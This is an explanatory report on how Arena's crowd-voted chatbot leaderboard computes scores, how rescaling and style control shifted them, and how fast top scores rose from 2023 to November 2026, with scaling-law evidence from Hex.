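# Arena benchmark scores across model generations, and whether the gains can be predicted

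## What an arena score is and what a gain in it means

Arena is a public website that ranks chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical fit turns the votes into one number per model, the arena score, which most users call its Elo, after the chess rating. LMSYS, a research group that grew out of a collaboration of five universities, opened the site in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it later became a standalone project called LMArena and had collected over three million votes by spring 2025. The project has since become a company, and both the company and the site are now called Arena.

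The site has separate leaderboards for text, code, search, images, video and other uses. The general chat board, Text Arena, has the longest record. Its top score, the highest arena score at a given date, is a popular measure of how fast AI is improving, and it has risen a good deal since 2023. Some observers think the rise is steady and can be extrapolated into next year. Others think it is flattening towards a ceiling, or that it comes from developers tuning their models to voters' taste and testing several private variants before listing the best one. All these interpretations depend on what a gain of, say, 50 points means.

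### How a vote comes about

The platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards have shifted, reports that visitors may continue the conversation before voting for either model, recording a tie, or rejecting both answers as bad. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Visitors can't choose which models they compare, and the platform changes the odds of each pairing as it adds and retires models.

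*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), written by the site's builders, explains why the site asks visitors to compare two answers instead of grading one. Nobody can hold tens of thousands of strangers to one grading rubric, but each of them can pick the better of two answers. Visitors also write their own prompts. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. English made up 77% of the conversations, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on a single exchange.

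Arena filters the votes it uses for the leaderboard. Since the first week it has used only votes that people cast before the models' names appeared, and a keyword filter removes conversations in which a model reveals its identity. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists later additions, including a September 2025 filter against users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

A larger change came on 12 May 2026, when Arena began to count votes from direct chats that it had converted into battles. In a direct chat a visitor talks to one model, and since March Arena had been converting 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. These battles bring longer and harder prompts, more coding, and conversations that are already under way. Arena found that voters in them favour the model on the left and models from the same company as the earlier turns, so it now estimates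 both effects in the fit and removes them. Visitors who see no winner can skip the vote, and Arena does not use the skips, so every vote from this source is for one model over the other.

### From votes to scores

The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one strength and derives the odds of any match from the difference between two strengths. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a voter prefers A is

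$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The table applies the formula to some typical gaps (author's arithmetic).

| Gap in points | Expected vote share of the higher model | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 to 1 |
| 10 | 51% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 20 | 53% | 1.12 to 1 |
| 50 | 57% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

Adding a given number of points to a model's score multiplies its odds of winning a vote by the same factor, wherever on the scale it starts. A rise from 1400 to 1450 and a rise from 1450 to 1500 both mean that the new model wins 57% of the votes against the old one. These gains measure how often people notice a difference and prefer the new model's answers, not how much better the answers are in any absolute sense.

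The software computes scores by maximum likelihood, which means it finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose three invented models, X, Y and Z, have 100 votes for each pair. X wins 64 votes against Y, and Y wins 64 against Z. Each result alone implies a gap of 100 points, so the formula predicts that X will win 76 votes against Z. If X wins only 70, no three scores can reproduce all three results. The maximum-likelihood scores then put X 83 points above Y and Y 83 points above Z, which corresponds to 62 votes for X against Y, 62 for Y against Z and 72 for X against Z (author's arithmetic). A model's score therefore summarizes its results against the whole field, and its result against any one opponent can differ from what the scores predict.

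The platform shows some pairs of models far more often than others, because votes between closely matched models are the most informative. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so that every pair counts equally in the fit.

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win for each side. Its older scoring script, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, treats "both are bad" votes the same way. Counting ties as half-wins pulls scores together. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public Arena dataset with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, so 18% of the votes were ties. At that rate, even a model that won every decisive vote against a rival would be credited with only 91% of the wins, which corresponds to a lead of about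 400 points (author's arithmetic). The direct-chat votes of 2026 contain no ties, so they should widen the gaps between scores a little, other things being equal.

### Why 400 points means ten to one

Moondra and colleagues also give a conversion table, which differs from the one above. In theirs, the stronger model wins 73% of votes at a gap of 400 points and 53% at a gap of 50, because their formula, $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}/400})$, uses the natural exponential instead of a power of ten. First and fiftieth place on the site were 50 points apart in early May 2026, so they conclude that the top model would win only 53% of votes against the fiftieth.

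Arena's own documents show that its scores use base ten. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (May 2023), specifies "the logistic curve with base 10". The scoring script defaults to a scale of 400 and a base of 10, as does the code from Arena's public notebook, which bryanyzhu (2024) reprinted in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*. The live board used these settings too. When a user reported a small mismatch between the board and the notebook (eduagarcia, in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*), a maintainer replied that both used the same data and parameters and that the difference was numerical error. Moondra and colleagues themselves write, in the main text of their paper, that 400 points correspond to odds of about 10 to 1, which is a win probability of 91%, not 73%.

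The confusion arises because statisticians usually write the Bradley-Terry model with the natural exponential, as Chiang and colleagues do. To convert a coefficient from that version into points, one multiplies it by 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174. Multiplying by 400 instead gives a scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 73%. Arena's script includes the natural logarithm of 10 in the fit, so multiplying its coefficients by 400 is correct.

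These documents date from 2023 and 2024, and Arena has since rewritten its software, but the published error margins give a way to check which scale the newer boards use. For a model with $n$ votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its log-odds is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), an automated copy of the board of 11 February 2026, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 35,513 votes and a margin of ±4 points. The expected 95% margin is ±3.6 points on the base-ten scale and ±8.3 on the base-e scale. Claude Opus 4.6 in its thinking mode has 3,679 votes and a published margin of ±10, and its expected margins on the two scales are ±11 and ±26 (author's arithmetic). The base-ten scale fits both models, so the 50-point gap in the example of Moondra and colleagues means 57% of the votes rather than the 53% they give.

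### Where the scale starts

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score changes no prediction, and someone has to choose a starting point. The older script starts from 1000 and then shifts all the scores so that llama-13b, an early model from Meta, has a score of 800. Later copies of the overall board show Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, at 1114 with a margin of zero, as expected if its score was fixed to set the scale.

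The choice can change the reported scores by hundreds of points. In the sample run in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software package behind the current boards, Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1124, 26 points ahead of the next model. On the live board of 22 June 2025, preserved in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a Google model was first with 1480, 34 points ahead of the next. The leads are similar, but the top scores differ by 356 points.

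Old Arena scores have to fall when stronger models join only if the scoring method fixes the average. The chess-style updates that the site used in 2023 did this, since each model entered with 1000 points and every vote moved points from one model to another. If ten models average 1000 and an eleventh arrives 200 points above them, the first ten must each drop by 18 points to restore the average, even though no votes between them have changed (author's arithmetic). With a fixed anchor, the old scores don't have to drop, because the anchor's score stays the same and the votes among the old models still determine the gaps among them. The stronger model just gets a higher score.

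Old scores may still move, because the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation. Each pair of models counts equally, so when Arena adds ten strong models, an old model's score depends more on its results against strong opponents. Its score falls if it does worse against them than the formula predicts, and rises if it does better. The voters also change, and Arena changes its filters and corrections, which has sometimes moved the scores of unchanged models by many points at once.

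Comparisons over several years depend on long chains of such estimates. If Mixtral 8x7B was also the anchor in February 2026, the leader's score of 1505 was 391 points above that of a model from late 2023, which implies that the leader would win 90% of votes between the two (author's arithmetic). Few people can have compared them directly, since the platform favours pairs of similar strength and retires old models. The 391 points are mostly a sum of many small gaps between models of similar strength, and the total is accurate only to the extent that such gaps can be added together.

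### How certain a score is

Arena gives a 95% confidence interval with each score. The early site computed it by bootstrap, refitting the scores many times on random resamples of the votes. Chiang and colleagues replaced this with a formula (the "sandwich" estimate) that stays valid in large samples even where the Bradley-Terry model does not hold exactly. LMArena's announcement of the new package also lists closed-form intervals among the improvements, along with a reweighting for models with few battles.

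On the board of 11 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) had 1505 ±10, Gemini 3 Pro 1486 ±4, and xAI's Grok 4.1 (thinking) 1475 ±4. The gaps of 19, 11 and 30 points correspond to vote shares of 53%, 52% and 54% (author's arithmetic). None of the three intervals overlap, so the order was fairly safe although the preferences were slight. In the method of Chiang and colleagues, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose interval lies wholly above its own. LMArena now prints both a raw rank and a rank spread, the range of places that the intervals allow. Grok's spread that day ran from fourth to seventh.

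The margin of error on the difference between two scores is wider than the margin on either score. If we treat the two estimates as independent, Claude's lead over Gemini was 19 ±11 points, a range of 8 to 30 points, or 51% to 54% of the votes (author's arithmetic). Many gains between one release and the next are this size, and a new model's margin is wider in its first days because it has few votes.

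These intervals cover only random variation among votes of the same kind, not changes in who votes or what people ask. On those changes, the work of Moondra and colleagues is informative despite the conversion error. In their data, opposite votes on the same pair of models cancel 72% of the decisive votes, so the majority side of a typical pair has about 64% (author's arithmetic). They trace much of the disagreement to language. Grok 4, among the top five overall, fell to rank 52 of 52 in the ranking from Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. Some of the contrast is surely noise, since they fitted rankings on groups with as few as 50 votes and then tested each ranking on the same votes that had produced it. But the score is still an average over a particular crowd, and a different mix of languages or tasks would give a different average for the same models.

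### Style control

Voters like long, well-formatted answers, sometimes regardless of what the answers contain. Style control is Arena's correction for this. It adds terms for the difference in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry fit:

$$\log_{10}\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{R_A - R_B}{400} + \beta \cdot (\text{style}_A - \text{style}_B)$$

The fit estimates the weights $\beta$ and the scores together from all votes. If longer answers win more often across the whole dataset, $\beta$ for length is positive, and a model that wins partly by length loses that part of its score. The method is simple enough that a university exercise, Model AI Assignments' *Ranking Large Language Models with LMArena*, has students estimate the stylistic effects by logistic regression. Arena uses extra terms of the same type to adjust for the left-side advantage and the same-company advantage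 in its direct-chat votes.

Style control can change the order of the top models. In June 2025 Cherry AI's copy of the leaderboard still showed ranks with and without it, and an xAI model that tied for third without style control was eighth with it. Which ranking better reflects quality is a matter of judgement. Longer answers often have more substance, so a fit that removes the effect of length also removes some of the benefit of a fuller answer. The fit also uses the same style weights for every model and prompt on a board, which is a strong assumption. In August 2025 Arena found that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to ranking search answers without style control while it studied the question. Top scores from different years can be compared only if they come from the same version.

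### The change of December 2023

For its first seven months, the site computed scores with the online Elo method used in chess. After each vote, both models' scores moved by K times the difference between the actual and the expected result, where K is a chosen step size. With K at 4, the value in Arena's script, a win between equally rated models shifts 2 points from the loser to the winner. Recent games weigh more than old ones, which suits a chess player whose skill changes over time but not a fixed model, because its score then depends on the order in which the votes arrived. LMSYS reduced this noise by averaging over 1,000 random reorderings of the votes, but the confidence intervals came out too wide.

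In December 2023 LMSYS announced the switch to the Bradley-Terry fit in a post in its *Chatbot Arena* series. It argued that it had the entire history of votes and could use all of it at once, and that most models do not change over time. It reported very similar mean ratings and almost the same ranking under both methods. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) later added in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that, in theory, the online score never converges to a model's true strength, while the Bradley-Terry fit does if such a strength exists.

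The new method also affects comparisons between dates because it assumes that a model stays the same, so LMSYS had to separate versions it had previously combined. "GPT-4" was split into the March 2023 version at 1201 and the June 2023 version at 1152, and any earlier score for GPT-4 mixes the two. With that gap, the March version would be expected to win 57% of votes between them (author's arithmetic). LMSYS could not tell at first whether users really preferred the older version. The site's users might have changed over the summer, and the March version had been removed in late June without being compared with the newer models. The team brought it back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well.

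The batch fit also recomputes every score at each update, so a model's score can differ from one snapshot to the next. One can therefore trace the top score over time from old snapshots, each computed with the method then in use, or from one recent snapshot that scores all models together, and the two histories may differ. The earliest scores are the most misleading to compare with later ones. Vicuna-13b, a small open model, led the first table in May 2023 with 1169, in a field of a few open models whose average was 1000. In December 2023, the far stronger June version of GPT-4 scored 1153 on a board with more than 40 models.

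### Two different things to forecast

A forecaster can try to predict the top score a year from now, or how much the next model in one developer's line will gain on the last one. A single release can show quite different gains on these two measures. On the board of 11 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) was 34 points above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking), which had 1471 ±5. This difference between a model and its predecessor in the same snapshot is the developer's jump. The same release raised the top score by only 19 points, because the best model from any other developer, Gemini 3 Pro, had 1486.

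The top score is the highest score from any developer. A disappointing release leaves it unchanged and a good release from any developer can raise it, so surprises from individual companies partly average out. The top score may therefore follow a smooth path even if nobody can predict any single jump. It also tends to be slightly too high, because it is the maximum of several noisy estimates. Opus 4.6 appeared twice at the top that day, in two modes that scored 1505 ±10 and 1503 ±9. If the two modes were equally good, the higher figure would overstate their true score by about three points on average (author's arithmetic).

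A jump can be negative, and it carries the sampling error of two models (for Opus 4.6, the jump is 34 ±11 points by the author's arithmetic). But it is less affected by changes in the scale than a top score is. When Arena moves the zero point, the scores of both models in a line shift equally and the jump stays the same, while a forecast of the top score can miss by a wide margin even if it was right about the models.

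## Top scores from 2023 to November 2026

Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset. In the announcement, Arena plotted the average score of the top five models on Text Arena, which rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. The curve joins scores from several scales, and the scores of some models that never changed have shifted by 100 points or more from one board to another. The gain per year therefore depends on how the boards are aligned.

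### The record holders

GPT-4 took the lead from Vicuna-13B when it joined in the site's second week. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) listed GPT-4 at 1274, 50 points above Anthropic's Claude-v1 and 119 above GPT-3.5. In March 2024 Claude 3 Opus became the first model from a company other than OpenAI to pass GPT-4. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* (2024) gave it 1253, against 1251 and 1248 for two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had regained the lead by 12 April, when The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that a newer GPT-4 version was first.

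For the following year, the best evidence is the dated copies of the board on Hugging Face. A sample row in their documentation shows the September 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o in first place with 1338. The row is undated, but the documentation's sample command loads the board of 24 October 2024. In the copy of 21 March 2025, xAI's Grok 3 has 1404 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has 1398, close enough that they share first place. Both rows list 9,871 votes and the same interval, which may be a copying error, though the scores themselves look sound. On the same board, OpenAI's o1 has 1351 and o1-preview has 1335, which people sometimes quote as o1's score. Neither is near first place.

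Cherry AI's copy of the leaderboard from 25 June 2025 omits the models' names but lists their developers, votes and scores. The top score is 1477, for a Google model that is almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still first on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in mid-October, but its score was 1451 and it shared first place with three other models. Grok 4.1 joined the board on 17 November 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro a day later. LLM Stats' *LMArena Text Leaderboard* lists a developer-reported score of 1483 for Grok 4.1 in its thinking mode. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed both Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

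The top score hardly changed over the next seven months. Claude Fable 5, which Arena added in June, led in August with about 1508. Google then took the lead with Gemini 4 Argon, added on 30 September, and Gemini 4 Carbon, added in late October. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page (2026) copies scores and their intervals from Arena's dataset. The 22 November board comes directly from Arena (2026) and covers 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

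| Date | Leader | Score | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 1169 | not printed | LMSYS |
| 8 May 2023 | GPT-4 | 1274 | not printed | LMSYS |
| 7 Dec 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1217 | not printed | LMSYS |
| 26 Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 1253 | not printed | Tom's Guide |
| 12 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 1256 on the board of March 2025 | +2/−3 | The Decoder, Hugging Face |
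| Autumn 2024 | ChatGPT-4o (September version) | 1338 | +3/−5 | Hugging Face |
| 21 Mar 2025 | Grok 3 | 1404 | +5/−6 | Hugging Face |
| 25 Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (name inferred) | 1477 | ±5 | Cherry AI |
| Mid-Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1451 | not printed | LMArena |
| 17 Nov 2025 | Grok 4.1 (thinking) | 1483 | not printed | LLM Stats |
| From Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1486 on 11 Feb 2026 | ±4 | Cherry AI |
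| 11 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1505 | ±10 | Cherry AI |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 1508; 1503 on 22 Oct | ±4 in October | LLM Reference for October |
| 22 Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1517 | ±7 | LLM Reference |
| 28 Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1528 | ±9 | LLM Reference |
| 22 Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | not printed | Arena |

The printed scores fall twice, in 2023 and again in 2025, although no leader ever got worse. Both falls come from the scale.

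### Why the scores of 2023 are too high

The chess-style updates of 2023 held the average near 1000, so the early scores had to fall as stronger models joined. Developer, licence and cut-off date identify eight of the first board's nine models in the June 2025 copy. Seven had lost between 66 and 154 points since May 2023, and the eighth, StableLM, still had 858. The average loss was about 90 points (author's arithmetic).

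The original GPT-4's score also fell, from 1274 in May 2023 to 1201 after the change to the Bradley-Terry fit in December, and then to 1186 in March 2025. The score of the GPT-4 Turbo version that led in December 2023 rose from 1217, based on 7,007 votes, to 1250, based on more than 100,000.

The scale became stable in spring 2024 and stayed that way for a year. Claude 3 Opus scored 1253 in March 2024 and 1247 in March 2025. The two versions of GPT-4 Turbo just behind it went from 1251 to 1250 and from 1248 to 1245. Published scores from that year are therefore fairly safe to compare directly, and the top score rose by 151 points, from 1253 to 1404.

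### The break of 2025

Scores from before and after the summer of 2025 are not directly comparable. Figures circulating early that year put GPT-3.5 at 1106 and GPT-4 Turbo at 1256, while an August snapshot has them at 1224 and 1314. The two GPT-4 Turbo scores are for different versions, with 1256 for the April 2024 version and 1314 for the January 2024 preview, GPT-4-0125. That preview scored 1245 in March 2025, so the like-for-like rise is 69 points, not 58. For GPT-3.5, the closest match in the June 2025 copy is the January 2024 version, at 1123.

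| Model | Early 2025 | 25 Jun 2025 | Later in 2025 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version, inferred) | 1106 | 1123 | 1224 (August) | +118 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 1245 | 1262 | 1314 (August) | +69 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1398 | 1415 | 1441 (October) | +43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not yet released | 1477 | 1451 (October) | −26 since June |

The change happened in two stages. Between March and June, almost all the models that can be matched by developer and a nearly unchanged vote count gained 16 to 18 points. The lowest-scoring model went from 800 to 817, and o1-preview went from 1335 to 1352. Such an even shift mostly moves the zero point of the scale and leaves the gaps between models nearly the same.

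In the second stage, between late June and October, scores rose and the gaps between them narrowed. GPT-3.5 gained another 101 points, GPT-4-0125 gained 52 and GPT-4.5 gained 26. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-0125 shrank from 139 points to 90, which lowers GPT-4-0125's expected share of the votes against GPT-3.5 from 69% to 63%. The gap between GPT-4-0125 and GPT-4.5 shrank from 153 to 127. So 100 points on the old scale correspond to about 65 on the new one in the lower range and about 83 in the upper range (author's arithmetic). These ratios come from three models, with scores read in August for two and October for one, and could easily be off by several points per hundred.

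Gaps narrowed even more near the top. In June, Gemini 2.5 Pro led OpenAI's three best models by 49, 49 and 62 points. In October, it led the same three by only 10, 11 and 12 points, which is nearly a tie.

Arena's November 2026 board supports the higher figure for GPT-4-0125. The page plots some models by price and lists the other 315 with their ranks but no scores. The only rank missing from the lower half of that list is 294th, so a plotted model must hold it. That model is almost certainly IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the weakest that Arena names on its price frontier, with a score of 1305. GPT-4-0125 ranks 283rd, which puts it at 1305 or a little above, far higher than its old score of 1245.

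In its post on the July 2025 vote data, LMArena (2025) wrote that it fixes Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 each time it calculates the leaderboard, but the live board does not fit that rule. In June 2025, the row that matches Mixtral has a score of 1131 and a margin of ±2, where a fixed score would have a margin of zero. If Mixtral had been at 1114 in November 2026, its distance from GPT-4-0125 would have grown from 131 points to at least 191 while the other gaps among old models were shrinking. A score of about 1200 is more likely, because Mixtral and GPT-3.5 have always had similar scores. The February 2026 leader would then have been about 300 points above Mixtral, instead of the 391 points that follow from fixing Mixtral at 1114, and its expected share of the votes against Mixtral would have been 85% instead of 90% (author's arithmetic).

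### Which changes moved the scores

Arena changed its method several times in those months and has kept changing it since. The dates below, except those of the first two entries, come from Arena's changelog, which begins in July 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 28 Aug 2024 | LMSYS introduces style control as a separate ranking |
| 27 May 2025 | A new site lets users vote again on follow-up questions |
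| 14 Jul 2025 | Arena thins out prompts that recur very often (about 10% of votes) and removes prompts that try to reveal a model's identity (under 4%) |
| 23 Jul 2025 | A new weighting counts battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear |
| By 26 Aug 2025 | Style control is the default |
| Sep 2025 | Arena drops misplaced image requests and users with anomalous votes, and marks some new scores as preliminary |
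| 13 Jan 2026 | A new data pipeline applies the filters consistently to all votes |
| 12 May 2026 | Battles from direct chats begin to count, with older ones added over the following month |

Arena's changelog does not record when style control became the default, but the change happened within a period of about two months. The June copy still sorts models by their plain scores and shows the rank with style control in a second column. On 26 August Arena exempted the search board from style control, which makes sense only if style control was already the default. The higher scores for old models in the August snapshot fit this timing.

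Style control is the most likely cause of the compression. When LMSYS (2024) introduced it, it corrected for answer length and the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. Newer models tend to use more of all of these, so the correction should help older models and reduce the lead of recent ones. The March 2025 board, which has both rankings, is consistent with this. The original GPT-4 ranked 84th without style control and 64th with it, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, more than a year younger, fell from 88th to 106th. With style control, GPT-4.5 was alone in first place and Grok 3 dropped to third. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro is first on both rankings in Cherry AI's June copy, so style alone does not obviously explain why it lost so much of its lead.

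Follow-up votes probably account for part of that. After a vote on the new site, a user can continue the conversation with two newly drawn models, which both receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds. LMArena found that counting all votes, rather than first votes only, lowered the scores of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and every Gemini model, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models did much better when the earlier answer had come from another Gemini model, so some of the loss seems to come from having to continue in another model's style.

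LMArena also reported more hard prompts and more coding on the new site, with hard prompts making up about a third of the total. The weight voters give to style stayed fairly stable. Nobody outside Arena can say exactly how much of the 26 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost, or the 101 that GPT-3.5 gained, came from the new default, the new weighting or the new votes. This matters little for comparisons across years, because the old models' scores reflect the combined effect.

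### How steady the scale has been since

The two large changes of 2026 barely affected the top scores. Arena reported that the January pipeline changed the rankings minimally, with larger swings only for models and boards with few votes. It expected the direct-chat votes to shift scores slightly.

Claude Opus 4.6 allows a direct test because it has been near the top since February. Its thinking mode scored 1505 ±10 that month, before direct-chat votes counted. Arena now lists what appears to be the same mode as "High", which stayed between 1503 and 1505 from August to November. The ordinary mode went from 1503 ±9 to 1496, a change within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1486 in February and ranked 24th in November. Models near that rank scored about 1485 on the October board, so its score has hardly changed either (author's estimate).

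The board is even steadier over a single month. Eight of the leading models have scores on both the 22 October and 22 November boards. Their scores changed by between −2 and +3 points, averaging +1 (author's arithmetic). The five models from Google and Meta all rose by two or three points, while the three from Anthropic barely moved. Differences this small could come from chance or a slightly different mix of voters.

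A few copies of the data give a different impression. LLM Reference, for example, lists a "snapshot trend" of −88 points between late October and 20 November, computed over six models. Arena's own board showed no such drop, so the site must be comparing different sets of models or different versions of the score.

New models' scores change more than those of established models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 1525 on one October leaderboard, 1517 by 22 October with about 10,000 votes, and 1520 a month later. Grok 4.1 lost eight points between its release and February 2026. A record set in a model's first days is therefore worth checking again a few weeks later. Arena's "preliminary" label, dating from September 2025, helps readers identify such early scores for models tested anonymously before release. The label stays until a model has received enough votes after its public launch.

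### Points per year

The original GPT-4, which led in May 2023, needs an estimated score on the present scale. In March 2025 it had 1186, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-0125, and interpolating between those two models' scores on the present scale gives 1276. This is probably a little low, since style control favours the original GPT-4 more than most models. Its rank of 307th in November 2026 means it scored no more than Granite's 1305. For March 2025, the series should use GPT-4.5, with 1441 on the present scale. Grok 3 led the published leaderboard that month, but it ranked only third with style control and had fallen to 14th by October.

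| Period | Leaders as printed | Points per year | Leaders on the present scale | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2023 to 21 Mar 2025 | 1274 to 1404 | 70 | 1276–1305 to 1441 | 73–88 |
| 21 Mar 2025 to 22 Nov 2026 | 1404 to 1527 | 73 | 1441 to 1527 | 51 |

The author calculated all the rates. With two distortions in the printed scores removed, the rate of gain is roughly a third lower after March 2025 than before. A line through the uncorrected scores has almost the same slope in both periods, but this is a coincidence. The inflated scores of May 2023 made the early gain look smaller than it was on the later scale, and the changes of 2025 added 43 points to the strongest model of that spring, which made the later gain look larger.

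The slowdown is even sharper on the old scale, which lacks the style control that discounts part of what voters liked. On the single board of March 2025, the top score had risen from 1186 to 1404 since May 2023, or 117 points a year. The 51 points a year since then correspond to about 62 points on the old scale, if the ratio from the upper range of the scale still holds. That ratio is a guess for models this far beyond those used to calculate it, but it would have to be very wrong to explain the difference between 117 and 62.

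The rate of gain varies a good deal over shorter periods. On the current scale, the top score rose by about 125 points in the year to March 2025, from around 1314 to 1441. It rose by 45 points in the next eight months, up to the arrival of Gemini 3 Pro, which is a rate of 68 a year. In the twelve months since then it has risen by 41. The year to March 2025 was the fastest in the record, and much of the argument over a slowdown depends on whether people take that year as normal.

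### Steps and plateaus

The top score rose unevenly. On the March 2025 board, the original GPT-4 had 1186 and the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo had 1250, so the top score stayed flat for about half a year and then jumped by 64 points. It gained only six more points by April 2024. New leaders followed quickly over the next ten months. GPT-4o of May 2024 had 1285, the September version of ChatGPT-4o had 1338 on a board from that autumn, and Grok 3 had 1404. The dated boards from this period are far apart, and there were probably smaller steps between them, which would make the climb more gradual than these three scores imply.

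Gemini 2.5 Pro then held the lead from June until mid-November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 together added more than 50 points in under three months, and after that came the longest pause in the record. The pause can be measured well on the board of 22 November 2026, because all its scores come from one fit. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, has 1503, Claude Fable 5, from June, has 1504, and Claude Opus 5.5, which joined on 25 September, has 1507. The top score therefore rose by four points in more than seven months, a gain too small for a month of voting to settle. Argon and Carbon then added 13 and 7 points within about a month.

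The average of the top five varies a little less than the top score because it depends on several models. It rose from about 1488 in February 2026 to 1516 in November (author's arithmetic), a gain of 27 or 28 points. The top score gained 22 over the same period, so the models behind the leader have caught up slightly. First place is less certain than it looks in a record table. On the late-October boards Carbon led Argon by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 11 on the difference, and by 22 November the lead had narrowed to 7, or 51% of the votes.

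## The case that gains follow a steady line

There is a theoretical reason to expect a steady trend beneath the steps and plateaus in Arena scores. Suppose a model's odds of winning a vote grow as a power of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and developers multiply that compute by a similar factor every year. The top score then rises by a similar number of points every year. Evidence that the odds grow this way comes largely from board games, where researchers can train hundreds of small players and rate them precisely. For chat models, the main support is a set of straight-line fits from February 2025.

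### From compute to points

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set out the algebra. They write the odds that A beats B as a ratio of strengths, $\gamma_A/\gamma_B$, which makes a rating $R = 400\log_{10}\gamma$. If strength grows as a power $\alpha$ of compute $C$, then

$$R = 400\,\alpha\,\log_{10} C + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying compute by ten adds $400\alpha$ points, whether the model was weak or strong to begin with. If compute also grows by a factor $g$ every year, the rating after $t$ years is

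$$R(t) = R(0) + 400\,\alpha\,\log_{10}(g)\cdot t$$

which is a straight line in time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and compute growing fourfold a year, two round numbers that serve only as an example, the score gains 120 points a year. If compute merely doubles each year, the gain drops to 60 (author's arithmetic).

In this example, staying on a straight line takes four times as much compute for each further 120 points as for the 120 before. The yearly gain can shrink for two unrelated reasons. Models may gain less from each tenfold increase in compute, or developers may take longer to reach the next one. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

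### Board games

The best-known test of the power law uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Jones varied compute by changing the depth and width of the networks and the length of training. About 2,800 saved versions of these players then played about 700 million matches against each other. Jones set the rating of perfect play to zero, using a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

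For each board size, Jones traced the frontier, the best rating that any player reached with a given amount of compute. The frontier is flat while players are no better than random, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. The fitted slope is 510 points per tenfold increase in compute, which Jones rounds to 500. A second evaluation, in which every player played the same top-rated opponent, gave a noisier frontier with a slope of 600. Jones could also predict the frontier on large boards from small ones, and the error shrank quickly as he added more boards to the fit.

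Jones describes the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, and offers a toy model that gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute draws two of every three numbers, and each number is equally likely to be the highest, so that player wins two-thirds of the time. Jones calls the match serendipity, based on the available evidence. The match is also approximate, because a two-thirds win rate corresponds to 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the fitted 510 points implies a 71% win rate (author's arithmetic).

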